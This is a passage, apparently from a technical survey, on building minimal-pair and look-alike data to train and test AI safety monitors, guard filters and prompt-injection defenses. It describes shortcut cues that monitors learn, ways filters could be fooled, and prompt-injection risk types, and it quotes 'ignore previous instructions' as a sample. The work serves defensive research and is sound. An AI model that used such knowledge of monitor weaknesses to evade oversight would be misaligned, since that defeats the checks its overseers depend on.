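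For minimal pairs, a third classifier should read only the edited record, without the request or the action. If it predicts the label well, a monitor may not need to check whether the record applies to the action. Both members of a pair have to be in the same set, either training or test. A score near 50% rules out only cues the classifier could learn.

None of these tests catches wrong labels, which are especially harmful in a minimal pair because they leave the monitor only irrelevant wording to learn from. People should judge each trace on its own, without seeing its partner or the intended label. The human audit by Chen and colleagues showed that wrong labels are common enough to justify the effort.

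Language models have been unreliable substitutes for this check. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with 90 people who chose labels for machine-edited texts. The models that agreed best with people came from a different family than the editor and had no extra training on the task. But even the best model's estimate of the share of labels that had flipped differed from the human figure by an average of 22.8 points. In one case, people found that 42% of Llama 3 70B's edits had reversed the sentiment, while the model's own estimate was about 86%. On inference, the models missed many flips that people had accepted. The people agreed with each other only moderately, and newer models may be better judges.

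*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful automatic process. The editor can declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet judges each result, and if an edit fails, Claude Opus gets one chance to correct it before the pipeline discards it. But the judge sees each edit's target, so its approval is not a blind label. Discarding failures may also remove unusual edits that would have added variety.

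Checking the edits seems worthwhile. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies opinions about particular features of a product or service, accuracy on edited pairs was 62.8% after training without edits, 68.7% with edits from a plain prompt, and 74.6% with validated edits. The validated edits also came from a different method, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

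Programs can do some of the checking when the agent's environment is runnable. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on blockchain tasks, confirms that the two starting states of a pair differ in exactly one declared fact, such as whether an account is locked. It then replays each version's reference solution in the other version and requires it to fail. This shows that the fact matters to the task, but not that an action is safe, so a person still has to judge whether the rule behind the label is right.

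## Adding safe examples that look dangerous

A label-flipping edit shows a monitor one way an action becomes dangerous, but the monitor may then react to the edited words wherever they appear. For example, it may block every upload whose policy record contains "prohibited". Developers can counter this with label-preserving edits and with safe look-alikes, which are safe traces with features that usually go with danger, such as a permitted upload whose policy record also mentions a prohibition.

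### False alarms in hate speech detection

Content moderation researchers faced this problem years before agent monitors existed. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech on data that included examples edited to flip their labels. These classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on test data from the same source but better on data from other sources. Estimates of each word's influence on the verdict showed that the edits had made the classifiers rely less on irrelevant words. The most useful edits either changed the words most closely tied to the concept, such as gendered words in a sexist post, or were highly varied.

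A year later, the same group's *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) tested classifiers on posts that use gendered words and the names of social groups harmlessly. Classifiers trained with edits wrongly flagged more of these posts than classifiers trained on the original data alone. The false-positive rate was highest after training on edits to the core words, which had been among the most useful edits in the earlier study. Mixing them with other edits, such as added negations, reduced the problem.

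This may be because ChatGPT and human editors both tended to remove words for groups of people. For example, if a worker changes "Women can't drive" to "Beginners can't drive", a classifier can learn to flag "Women won both races" too. The word "women" matters to the original post, but only in combination with the rest of the sentence.

These experiments used BERT-era classifiers, and a current language model is less likely to treat a single word this way. But a monitor trained on agent traces could make the same mistake with facts. For example, it could learn from pairs about grants that a missing grant always means danger.

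### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) gave a formal definition of ignoring an irrelevant feature in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification*. Let *Z* be a surface cue, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if the cue had the value *z*. A classifier *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for every text and all values *z* and *z′*:

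*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*))

In the upload example, *Z* could be the tag that the staging software leaves on documents. An invariant monitor gives the trace the same score with and without the tag. Adding or removing the tag is a label-preserving edit, so a developer can train on both versions of the trace with the same label or penalize any difference between their scores.

Veitch and colleagues also studied what to do without edited copies. An invariant classifier leaves a statistical pattern in ordinary data, and a developer can train for that pattern. Which pattern is right depends on how the data came about:

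- If the label came first and shaped the text, the scores should be independent of the cue among examples with the same label.
- If the text came first and people then labeled it, and the cue correlates with the label only through a common cause, the scores should be independent of the cue overall.

Choosing the wrong pattern can penalize a perfect monitor. The pipeline behind *AgentDoG* decides in advance which traces will be dangerous. If 80% of the tagged traces and 20% of the untagged ones in such a pipeline turn out dangerous, a perfect monitor flags the two groups at those same rates. A penalty for any overall difference between the groups would push it toward wrong verdicts, while a penalty that compares only dangerous traces would not penalize it. The second pattern would suit traces from real use if, for example, a stricter team labeled the tagged ones. A developer who combines synthetic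 and real traces may therefore need a different penalty for each source.

In October 2026, Demir, Shen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' answers in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the two answers should be equivalent. In 379 pairs, the answers should differ, for example when one prompt asks for notable female filmmakers and the other for male ones. In the remaining 466, the answers could be equivalent or different.

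The researchers then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, with a second model, the reward model, scoring each answer. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score for the prompt about a white person in 69.0% of comparisons, and for the prompt about a man in 73.8%. Ordinary training on these scores made the small model's answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender.

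The best of four remedies swapped words such as "he" and "she", then compared the two sets of answers under the same prompt. This canceled out the reward model's preference for one prompt. The remedy received the highest ratings for consistent treatment, with little loss of general quality. But under all four remedies, the bias still grew beyond the starting model's level, though more slowly.

Another remedy penalized any difference in the model's next-word probabilities when the person's race or gender changed. The model then did well on tests with fixed answer choices, but its longer answers still varied with race or gender. A monitor that gives only a verdict is doing something similar to a fixed-choice test, but one that writes out its reasons could have the same problem the model had with longer answers.

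Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the remedies only where the answers should match. According to the language models that rated the answers, the trained models still used race and gender where these were relevant. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the best remedy scored below ordinary training. Teaching a monitor to ignore tags could similarly make it less responsive to a real safety fact, so a developer should measure its response to both.

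### Surface cues in prompt-injection filters

Recent safety filters react to surface cues much as the hate speech classifiers did. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text a model will read, to divert the model from its task. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used harmless text to test whether defenses against these attacks react to three cues: the position of the text, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics.

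To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with one of two defenses, StruQ or SecAlign. The table shows the percentage of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, that each model failed to answer.

| Model and defense | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
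| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The Llama figures are hard to interpret because the prompt put the second question in a separate input field, and these defenses teach a model not to follow instructions in that field. Leaving the question unanswered may partly be the intended behavior. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same field, so those results are better evidence that position alone can trigger a rejection. Li and colleagues counted any response without a recognizable answer as a rejection, so some of the rejections may be responses that were cut short.

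For attack words, they used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, then removed those words. The table shows the percentage of prompts that five separate filters rejected.

| Filter | With attack words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

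The words affected most of the filters, especially ProtectAIv2, but they don't explain most of the false alarms. LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7% of the prompts without these words, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Something else about these prompts, perhaps their subject or style, must also have resembled an attack.

The evidence on topics is weaker. Li and colleagues report that the defended models lost accuracy on exam subjects missing from their defense training. But three of the four average scores they give match the averages from the two-question prompts, so the effect of topic is hard to separate from the effect of position.

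They suggest also training on harmless examples that look like attacks, but did not test this. For an agent monitor, such examples could include a harmless instruction at the end of a long tool result, or a security manual that quotes "ignore previous instructions".

### Harmless twins for harmful prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a filter trained on this kind of example. The filter checks whether a user's prompt is harmful before the prompt reaches a language model. The company released two versions in July 2026, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

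For each narrow category of harm, the developers described a harmless twin that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about a fire investigation report can both mention accelerants and ignition points. The harmless purpose comes from a list of nine, including legal, historical, scientific, journalistic and clinical uses. Language models then generated pairs of prompts from these descriptions, and the pool of generated data included 155,769 harmless twins.

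The twins are not strictly minimal pairs, because changing the purpose can change most of a sentence, and this can introduce new cues. The descriptions of harmless twins name real statutes, court cases, agencies and datasets. If those names carry over into the prompts, the filter could learn to treat a reference to a statute as a sign of safety, and an attacker could exploit this by adding one. The developers did guard against some other cues by applying the same disguises, such as role-play, claims of authority and encoded text, to both members of a pair, which leaves their labels unchanged.

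*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive:

- A boundary false positive is a safe prompt close to a real harm, such as a question about treating an eating disorder.
- A baseline false positive is an everyday prompt that the filter flags for some incidental feature, such as an aggressive tone or unusual formatting.

Twins address the first kind of error, while the second requires ordinary safe prompts from many areas. In the final data, 35.0% of prompts were harmful, 47.9% were safe but close to a harm, and 17.2% were ordinary. The same distinction applies to agent monitors. A monitor might wrongly block a permitted upload because the policy record also mentions a prohibition. It might also block a routine file search because the file names look odd, and more upload pairs would not fix that error.

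The smaller version of the filter averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open model. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. But no experiment removed the twins from training, so these scores do not show that pairing helped.

Other features of the training data could explain the lead. The developers modeled the style of their synthetic prompts on real ones, including prompts from several of the benchmarks' training sets. The larger version led by the most on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the developers had drawn prompts from the training sets of both.

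The filter also still over-blocks. In a sample of its errors that the developers reviewed, the benchmark label was wrong for only 3% of the false positives. The filter also doesn't read tool calls or their results, so even a clean test of the twins would cover harmful requests, not the unsafe tool use that many agent monitors have to catch.

### When only harmful prompts are translated

A filter can learn the wrong signal when an edit appears in only the harmful or only the safe examples. For an early version of the filter, the developers translated only the harmful prompts to cover more languages. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

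Translating an example doesn't change whether it is harmful, so the translations were all labeled correctly. But Chinese text appeared only in harmful examples, which made the language itself a cue for harm. To fix this, the developers translated the harmless twins too, into 46 languages in all.

This worked only in part. The table shows the share of safe prompts that each version of the final filter flagged, in percent.

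| Language group | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Languages in Arabic script | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 52.6 |

By these figures, the filter no longer flagged safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean much more often than in English, but it flagged more than half of those in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The English rates are uncertain because the accompanying discussion uses much lower ones. For the smaller version, it uses 4.3%, the rate it reports for the English benchmarks.

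*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the remaining errors mainly to a shortage of harmful prompts in those languages, but its own data makes this doubtful. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the filter did far better. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause missed harm than false alarms. Other possible causes are poor translations and an underlying model that is weaker in these languages.

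A team can easily repeat the original mistake by rewriting only its dangerous traces to use new tool names, or by converting only those traces to another log format. The new names or format will then predict danger, so the team should apply every edit that leaves the labels unchanged to both traces in a pair.

### Keeping related examples in one data split

Randomly splitting prompts into training and test data can separate a prompt from its twin or edited copy. The training set in *HaloGuard 1.0* holds 97.45% of all prompts, so if the developers had assigned each prompt separately, about 97% of the test prompts with a twin would have had that twin in the training set. The test would then have partly measured whether the filter recognized a familiar topic.

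They avoided this by assigning each family of prompts as a whole to training, testing, or a third set for evaluation during development. A family contains the original prompt, its twin, every disguised or encoded version, and all translations.

Splitting a family between training and test data can distort the score in either direction. A monitor that copies the label of the most similar training example will get a test example wrong if that training example is a label-flipping twin, but will get it right, without understanding anything, if it is a translation or a reworded copy. Splitting families is therefore likely to make a monitor look better than it is when the data has many label-preserving copies.

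For agent traces, a family should include everything from the same original run. A stricter test also groups all traces from the same template or tool environment, since two uploads may be nearly identical except for their file names.

### Direct tests of paired safe examples

Two studies come closer to testing whether paired examples help a safety classifier, though both use images. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) changed unsafe images into safe ones by editing only the unsafe part. GPT-4o wrote the editing instructions, an image model carried them out, and GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the right things had changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving 1,510 pairs.

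The researchers then tested whether the pairs let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal representations of existing image models, using 2 to 32 images per class plus edited safe versions of the unsafe images. These classifiers did better on new, unedited images than classifiers trained without the edited versions.

Every edited image was safe, so signs of editing predicted safety in the training data. That cue can't explain the gain, because the test images had no edits. The gain might instead come from having more training images. Helbling and colleagues don't describe a comparison with the same number of additional unedited images, and they show the size of the gain only in a graph. Their result suggests that pairs can help when labeled images are scarce, but not that an edited image helps more than a new one.

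*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) introduced JudiAct, a monitor for assistants that read both images and text. JudiAct can allow a request, allow it with a warning, ask for more information, or refuse. Its training data included 2,605 pairs of examples that differ in one factor and 288 groups of four that match each of two images with each of two requests. In one group, the images are two views of a lifting sling, only one of which shows damage, and the requests are to lift a load and to use the sling in a lesson without a load. The damage calls for a warning only when someone plans to lift a load.

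Some of the pairs are label-preserving, which means the verdict should stay the same when, for example, the order or numbering of the safety rules changes. JudiAct chose the correct action for both versions in 88.89% of such pairs.

The training also uses the link between related cases. An additional loss compares the correct assignment of labels within a group with every other way of distributing the same labels. For two cases with a yes-or-no label, it simplifies to:

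loss = ln(1 + *o*ₛ / *o*ₐ)

Here *o*ₐ and *o*ₛ are the monitor's odds of danger for the dangerous case and the safe case, where odds are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. If both cases get the same odds, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A monitor therefore cannot get below 0.69 by blocking everything with equal confidence.

The loss alone does not produce correct verdicts. Suppose the monitor gives the dangerous case a 99.9% probability of danger and the safe one 60%. The odds are 999 and 1.5, far enough apart that the loss is almost zero, yet a monitor that blocks anything above 50% would block both. He et al. therefore combine this loss with ordinary training on each label.

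Adding the loss raised the average F1 across the four actions from 74.02% to 75.19% for requests, and from 70.13% to 70.68% for proposed answers. But on SIUO, an outside benchmark of harmless-looking images and requests that are risky together, the share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from 43.11% to 40.72% when the monitor acted before the answer, and from 46.71% to 45.51% when it acted afterwards. SIUO has only 167 items, so the larger drop is about four items.

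These differences are small in both directions. The comparison also appears to remove only the loss and keep the paired examples in the training data. It therefore measures how much it helps to tell the monitor which examples are paired, as Teney and colleagues did with their penalty, but not how much the paired examples themselves contribute.

### Look-alikes for agent traces

A developer can plan safe look-alikes by listing the shortcuts a monitor might take. Each look-alike breaks one shortcut, and a dangerous counterpart keeps the monitor from learning that the look-alike's other features mean safety. Some possibilities are:

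| Possible shortcut | Safe look-alike | Dangerous counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Block when a document has the tag | Tagged file, and the policy permits the upload | Untagged file, and the policy forbids the upload |
| Block when the record says "prohibited" | The record prohibits transfers to another company, and the file goes to the partner | The same record, and the file goes to the other company |
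| Block when there is no approval | The agent shares a public price list, which needs no approval | The agent shares the sales file |
| Block when a file contains a customer's name | The agent sends a customer their own invoice | The agent sends it to a different customer |

The dangerous counterparts also reduce the number of traces a developer needs. Suppose the data has 500 dangerous traces, 400 of them tagged, and 500 safe traces, 100 of them tagged. The tag stops predicting danger once tagged and untagged traces are equally likely to be dangerous. There are several ways to get there:

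| Traces added | Number | Tagged traces that are dangerous | Untagged traces that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Safe tagged traces | 1,500 | 20% | 20% |
| 300 safe tagged and 300 dangerous untagged traces | 600 | 50% | 50% |
| A copy of every trace with the tag added or removed | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Adding only safe look-alikes takes 1,500 new traces and leaves the data 80% safe. The monitor may then block fewer safe actions but miss more dangerous ones. Similarly, the HaloGuard filter caught fewer harmful English prompts when safe translations grew to 65.6% of its training data. Adding both safe and dangerous traces takes only 600 new traces and keeps the labels balanced.

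Copying every trace takes more examples than that, but a program can add or remove a tag with little computation, and the label stays correct as long as the tag is irrelevant. The copies help only with the cue the developer has identified. Look-alikes from real work can also contain combinations of features that nobody planned, which is one reason to include harmless uses of the same tools, as Zheng and colleagues did for *StepGuard*.

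## Making pairs by inserting a risk into a harmless trace

Developers can record many harmless agent runs, but dangerous runs are rare. One way to produce pairs in bulk is to insert risks into harmless traces. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on data made this way. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such data only to test existing monitors.

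### How AuraGen builds a risky plan

AuraGen, Huang and colleagues' pipeline, works with plans. A plan lists an agent's intended tool calls before the agent runs any of them, so it contains no tool results. For the upload to the partner company, a monitor would see that the agent intends to read the policy record, but not the record's contents. Zheng and colleagues point out that each plan also has a single label rather than one for each step.

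AuraGen gives a language model a description of an environment, its tools and any constraints. The model writes a user request and a harmless plan to fulfill it. AuraGen then picks one of eight risk categories: privacy violations, financial loss, misinformation, loss of availability, unauthorized actions, outside attacks, bias, and missing accountability.

It also picks one of four ways to insert the risk, some of which should be harder to spot than others. Suppose the harmless plan is to find the sales file, read the policy record, upload the file to the partner's server and send the user a confirmation. The four methods could change it like this:

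| Method | What it changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Replaces one action | The agent uploads the file to a public folder |
| Several steps | Replaces consecutive actions | The agent skips the policy record and uploads the whole customer database |
| New ending | Cuts the plan short and adds a harmful ending | After reading the policy record, the agent deletes the sales folder |
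| Bridge | Replaces the middle but keeps the last action | The agent sends the file to a stranger, then sends the user the planned confirmation |

Each method accounts for about a quarter of the data. Only the single-step method comes close to producing minimal pairs, because the others can change several tools and the length of the plan at once.

All four methods change what the agent does, whereas the policy-record pair kept the upload the same and changed whether the policy allowed it. A monitor can often recognize an inserted action as harmful without reading the rest of the plan, because deleting the sales folder looks bad whatever is in the policy record. AuraGen's pairs therefore teach which actions are harmful better than they teach when an ordinary action becomes harmful.

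### When the inserted risk contradicts later steps

Replacing a step can leave the steps after it without a purpose, or make them impossible:

| Step | Harmless plan | After the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the March sales file | Find the March sales file |
| 2 | Read the policy record | Read the policy record |
| 3 | Upload a copy to the partner's server | Move the file to a stranger's server |
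| 4 | Archive the local file | Archive the local file |
| 5 | Tell the partner that the file has arrived | Tell the partner that the file has arrived |

In the risky plan, step 4 tries to archive a file that is no longer there, and step 5 announces a delivery that never happened. A monitor could flag the plan for either error without checking who received the file. It would then miss a more careful theft, in which the agent sends the stranger a copy and everything else still works. It could also block a harmless run in which the agent archives the same file twice.

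Suppose a share *c* of the risky plans and a share *d* of the harmless ones contain a visible contradiction. A monitor that looks only for contradictions has this accuracy on the pairs:

accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *d*) / 2

If *c* is 60% and *d* is 2%, the monitor is right 79% of the time. Filtering the data until *c* is 20% lowers this to 59%. The shortcut stops working only when contradictions are equally common in harmless and risky plans.

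Huang and colleagues recognized this problem and trained a reward model to help filter the plans. It scores each risky plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Two concern contradictions, namely whether the inserted actions fit the sequence and whether they leave the system in a state that allows the next original action. For example, copying a report to an outside server and keeping the original meets the second criterion, but deleting payment records just before the agent updates account balances does not. The other three are whether an attacker would gain enough to justify the effort, whether the plan includes a convincing explanation of the risk, and whether the risk category is right.

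The reward model learned from scores by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues compared its scores with human ones in three groups. The correlation for whether the actions fit the sequence was 0.80 and 0.83 in two groups but only 0.46 in the third, the lowest figure for any criterion. The filter may therefore miss some of the contradictions it is supposed to remove.

### Training and testing the Safiron monitor

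Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 examples and used data from AuraGen to train Safiron, a monitor with 8 billion parameters. They trained it first on the labeled plans directly, then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, Safiron received a full point for recognizing a harmless plan or for detecting a risk and naming its category correctly. It received half a point if it detected a risk but named the wrong category.

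The test set, Pre-Exec Bench, has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight language models wrote the plans and inserted the risks by the same four methods. Three reviewers checked each pair, and Huang and colleagues kept only the pairs that all three approved. The table shows results in percent. The paper does not report the false alarm rates, but they follow from the first two columns and the number of plans in each class.

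| Model | Overall accuracy | Risky plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | Right category, among detected risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.5 | 99.0 | 95 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 82.2 | 54 | 31.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 79.3 | 49 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2 | 60.2 | 31 | 24.7 |
| Safiron, first stage only | 95.6 | 93.9 | 3 | 56.6 |
| Safiron, both stages | 94.9 | 97.3 | 7 | 64.6 |

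The general models did little better than the 59.9% accuracy of calling every plan harmless, and GPT-5 did worse. Safiron did far better, but it had trained on plans made by the same four methods. The second stage of training reduced the share of missed risks from 6.1% to 2.7% but roughly doubled the false alarms.

Safiron assigned the wrong category to about a third of the risks it detected. We would expect this from a monitor that detects insertions rather than dangers, but the errors may also occur because the categories overlap. For example, leaking a file can be both a privacy violation and an unauthorized action.

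The test set may also contain a cue that gives away which plans are risky. To keep one model's style from dominating, Huang and colleagues allowed one model to write the harmless plan and another to insert the risk. Any plan written by two models is therefore risky. Safiron could not have learned this cue, because a single model, Mixtral 8x22B, generated its training data. But all of AuraGen's edits turn harmless plans into risky ones, so any other sign of editing also predicts danger.

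### How the training data affected Safiron

Huang and colleagues varied the filter on 4,000 training examples, with one harmless plan for every three risky ones. The table shows the results, in percent, after the first stage of training.

| Filter | Overall accuracy | Risky plans flagged | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 91.8 | 55.6 |
| Average score above 2 | 94.8 | 91.6 | 54.9 |
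| Every score above 2 | 94.8 | 90.6 | 54.1 |
| Classifier trained on reviewers' decisions | 95.1 | 91.5 | 60.2 |

The last filter takes the reward model's five scores and predicts whether human reviewers would keep the plan. It helped Safiron name the right category but did not increase the share of risky plans that Safiron flagged. Perhaps few plans contained contradictions, or Safiron did not rely on them. The test plans may also contain contradictions that the reviewers overlooked, in which case filtering the training data could remove a shortcut without improving the score.

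The classifier learned from decisions that reviewers made while building Pre-Exec Bench. Huang and colleagues excluded the benchmark's plans from Safiron's training, but the reviewers' decisions still influenced which training plans were kept. Some of the gain may come from training plans that resemble the test plans more closely.

The ratio of harmless to risky plans mattered much more than the filter. Going from three harmless plans per risky one to four risky plans per harmless one raised the share of risks detected by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 at a fixed ratio often added only 2 to 5 points. The benefit leveled off between four and six risky plans per harmless one, and Huang and colleagues chose four.

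This ratio is compatible with pairing if every harmless plan appears with four risky versions. A monitor can't tell from the shared context which plans are risky, because 80% of the plans are risky in every context. But such data also rewards a monitor for flagging a plan when in doubt, which could lead to over-blocking.

The mix of easy and hard examples also mattered in the second stage. Training only on plans that Safiron got wrong after the first stage made learning unstable. Adding plans it got right fixed this, but too many of these easy plans lowered performance again.

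These experiments show that a model can learn to detect inserted risks, but they did not test whether pairing each risky plan with its harmless original helps. That would require a second monitor trained on the same number of harmless and risky plans that did not share a context.

### Safiron on other data

Huang and colleagues also tested Safiron on plans that two people had edited by hand. The plans came from two multi-agent systems, with 50 harmless and 50 risky plans for each. Safiron was right more than 90% of the time when a second model first converted the plans into its usual format. This suggests that Safiron had not just learned one language model's editing style. But AuraGen had generated the harmless plans, so they resembled the training data, and the risky ones were still edited copies.

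Zheng and colleagues tested Safiron on three outside benchmarks of completed traces. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two general models:

| Benchmark | Safiron | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATBench* | 63.2 | 57.0 | 65.9 |
| R-Judge | 53.5 | 70.0 | 91.8 |
| ASSE Security | 52.6 | 84.6 | 91.3 |

Safiron was much less accurate on these three benchmarks than on Pre-Exec Bench, and on two of them it did worse than a general model half its size. One possible reason is that it had learned features specific to inserted risks. But Safiron was trained on plans, while these benchmarks include tool results and define danger somewhat differently, which could also explain the drop.

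### How TraceSafe edits recorded traces

*TraceSafe* starts from recorded traces, which include tool results. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran five models on multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark of tool use and kept only the runs that worked perfectly. They then edited these traces to create 12 types of risk, with 90 traces of each type:

| Area | Risk type | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
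| Prompt injection | In a tool's description | Adds a malicious instruction to the description |
| Prompt injection | In a tool's result | Replaces the result with a malicious instruction |
| Privacy | Personal data | Has the agent pass the user's data to a tool that doesn't need it |
| Privacy | Access key | Has the agent pass a key to a tool that doesn't need it |
| Privacy | Internal data | Has the agent pass on internal data it came across earlier |
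| Hallucination | Ambiguous argument | Removes a unit or format, such as the currency, from a tool's description |
| Hallucination | Invented tool | Replaces a tool's name with a plausible fake |
| Hallucination | Invented value | Removes a value from the request, so that the agent appears to make it up |
| Hallucination | Redundant argument | Adds a value that nobody requested |
| Hallucination | Missing type | Removes the rule that says, for example, that a value must be a number |
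| Interface | Version conflict | Adds an outdated version of a tool |
| Interface | Wrong description | Makes a tool's description contradict its name or inputs |

For each step and risk type, the pipeline first checks whether the edit makes sense there. A program then makes the edit by inserting and deleting fields, which avoids unnecessary rewriting. A language model may supply some of the wording, such as the name of a fake tool. The program edits only the agent's first call to each tool. The location of the edit identifies the risky step, so no human annotator has to label it.

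The program also deletes every step after the edited one, so no later step can contradict the edit. This prevents such contradictions more thoroughly than AuraGen's filter does, although AuraGen's new-ending method also removes the original later steps. The edit can still contradict earlier steps. For example, an agent that checks the partner's address and then sends the file to a stranger for no apparent reason would look odd even if the trace ended there.

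Cutting only the risky traces can also introduce a cue, because they will tend to be shorter and to break off in the middle of a task. This matters little for testing models that have never trained on such traces, but developers who want to train on them should cut both versions of a pair at the same step.

In seven of the 12 types, those concerning hallucination and interfaces, the risk is itself an inconsistency. In one example, a user asks for a file named "project_summary.txt". The edit removes the name from the request, but the agent still uses it, so the trace counts as unsafe because the agent appears to have invented the name. In another, the edit marks a tool setting as outdated, and the trace counts as unsafe even though the agent never uses that setting. GPT-5 mini classified both traces as safe, which is defensible. Professional security experts helped check ten traces of each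 type, but these examples suggest that some labels reflect technical faults more than danger.

### What the 20 monitors detected

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested 13 general language models and seven specialized monitors without training any of them on the edited traces. The table shows the percentage of risky and harmless traces that six of them flagged when given a description of the risks and required to answer safe or unsafe. The figures for risky traces are averages over the 12 types. For some models they differ from the published averages, which appear to include the harmless traces by mistake.

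| Model | Risky traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (specialized) | 29.5 | 13.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (specialized) | 18.1 | 3.7 |

The general models over-blocked, while the two specialized monitors missed most of the risks. Qwen3-14B flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell dangerous traces from safe ones.

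It did much better when it had to choose between "harmless" and the four areas of risk, classifying 83.1% of risky traces and 84.0% of harmless ones correctly. But the same change made GPT-5 mini miss most risks, and it classified only 10.4% of the risky traces correctly. A monitor's score can therefore depend heavily on how the question is asked.

The easiest risks to detect included leaked data and malicious instructions in tool results. Chen, Huang and colleagues note that the easy types tend to have the risky step near the end of the trace and to leave visible signs in the data, such as an exposed key or a call that doesn't match the tool's definition.

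### Skill with structured data and the ability to judge risk

Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared the models' scores on these traces with their scores on other tests. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those on a test that asks models to spot false statements in text written from structured data, and 0.63 with those on a coding test. The correlation was 0.05 for StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to make it answer harmful requests. They conclude that the main obstacle for monitors is reading structured data, not a lack of safety training.

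This finding weakens the claim that a monitor with a high score on edited traces tracks risk. A monitor may need to read structured data to judge danger, since it can't assess an upload without finding its destination. But reading that data may also be enough to get the label right without judging danger. This is likely for a large part of the benchmark, because a monitor can detect many of the seven types based on inconsistencies by comparing a call with the request or the tool's definition.

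The benchmark can't separate these explanations because all its harmless traces come from clean runs. It would also need harmless traces with similar irregularities, such as an extra argument that does no harm.

The correlation with StrongREJECT doesn't show that safety training is useless for monitors, because refusing a harmful request is a different task from judging another agent's actions. Also, with only 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

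### Putting the risk in both versions

A developer can also insert a risk into both traces of a pair and vary how the agent responds. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from long, real, harmless traces, inserts a risk, and simulates an agent that handles it safely or unsafely. For example, the risk could be an instruction in a document to send the sales file to a stranger. The agent ignores the instruction in the safe trace and obeys it in the dangerous one.

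The malicious instruction therefore can't serve as a cue. The simulation also produces later steps that follow from the agent's choice, and the pipeline checks each trace and repairs errors. *StepGuard* similarly regenerates the steps after the risky one. But the two traces can then differ in many ways besides the decision that made one dangerous.

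## Making pairs by branching from a shared history

A developer can also run an agent up to the risky decision and generate several continuations from that point. The resulting traces are word-for-word identical up to that decision. Zheng and colleagues used this method to train StepGuard, a monitor with 4 billion parameters that they released in August 2026. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on training agent monitors with pairs.

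### How StepGen builds a group of traces

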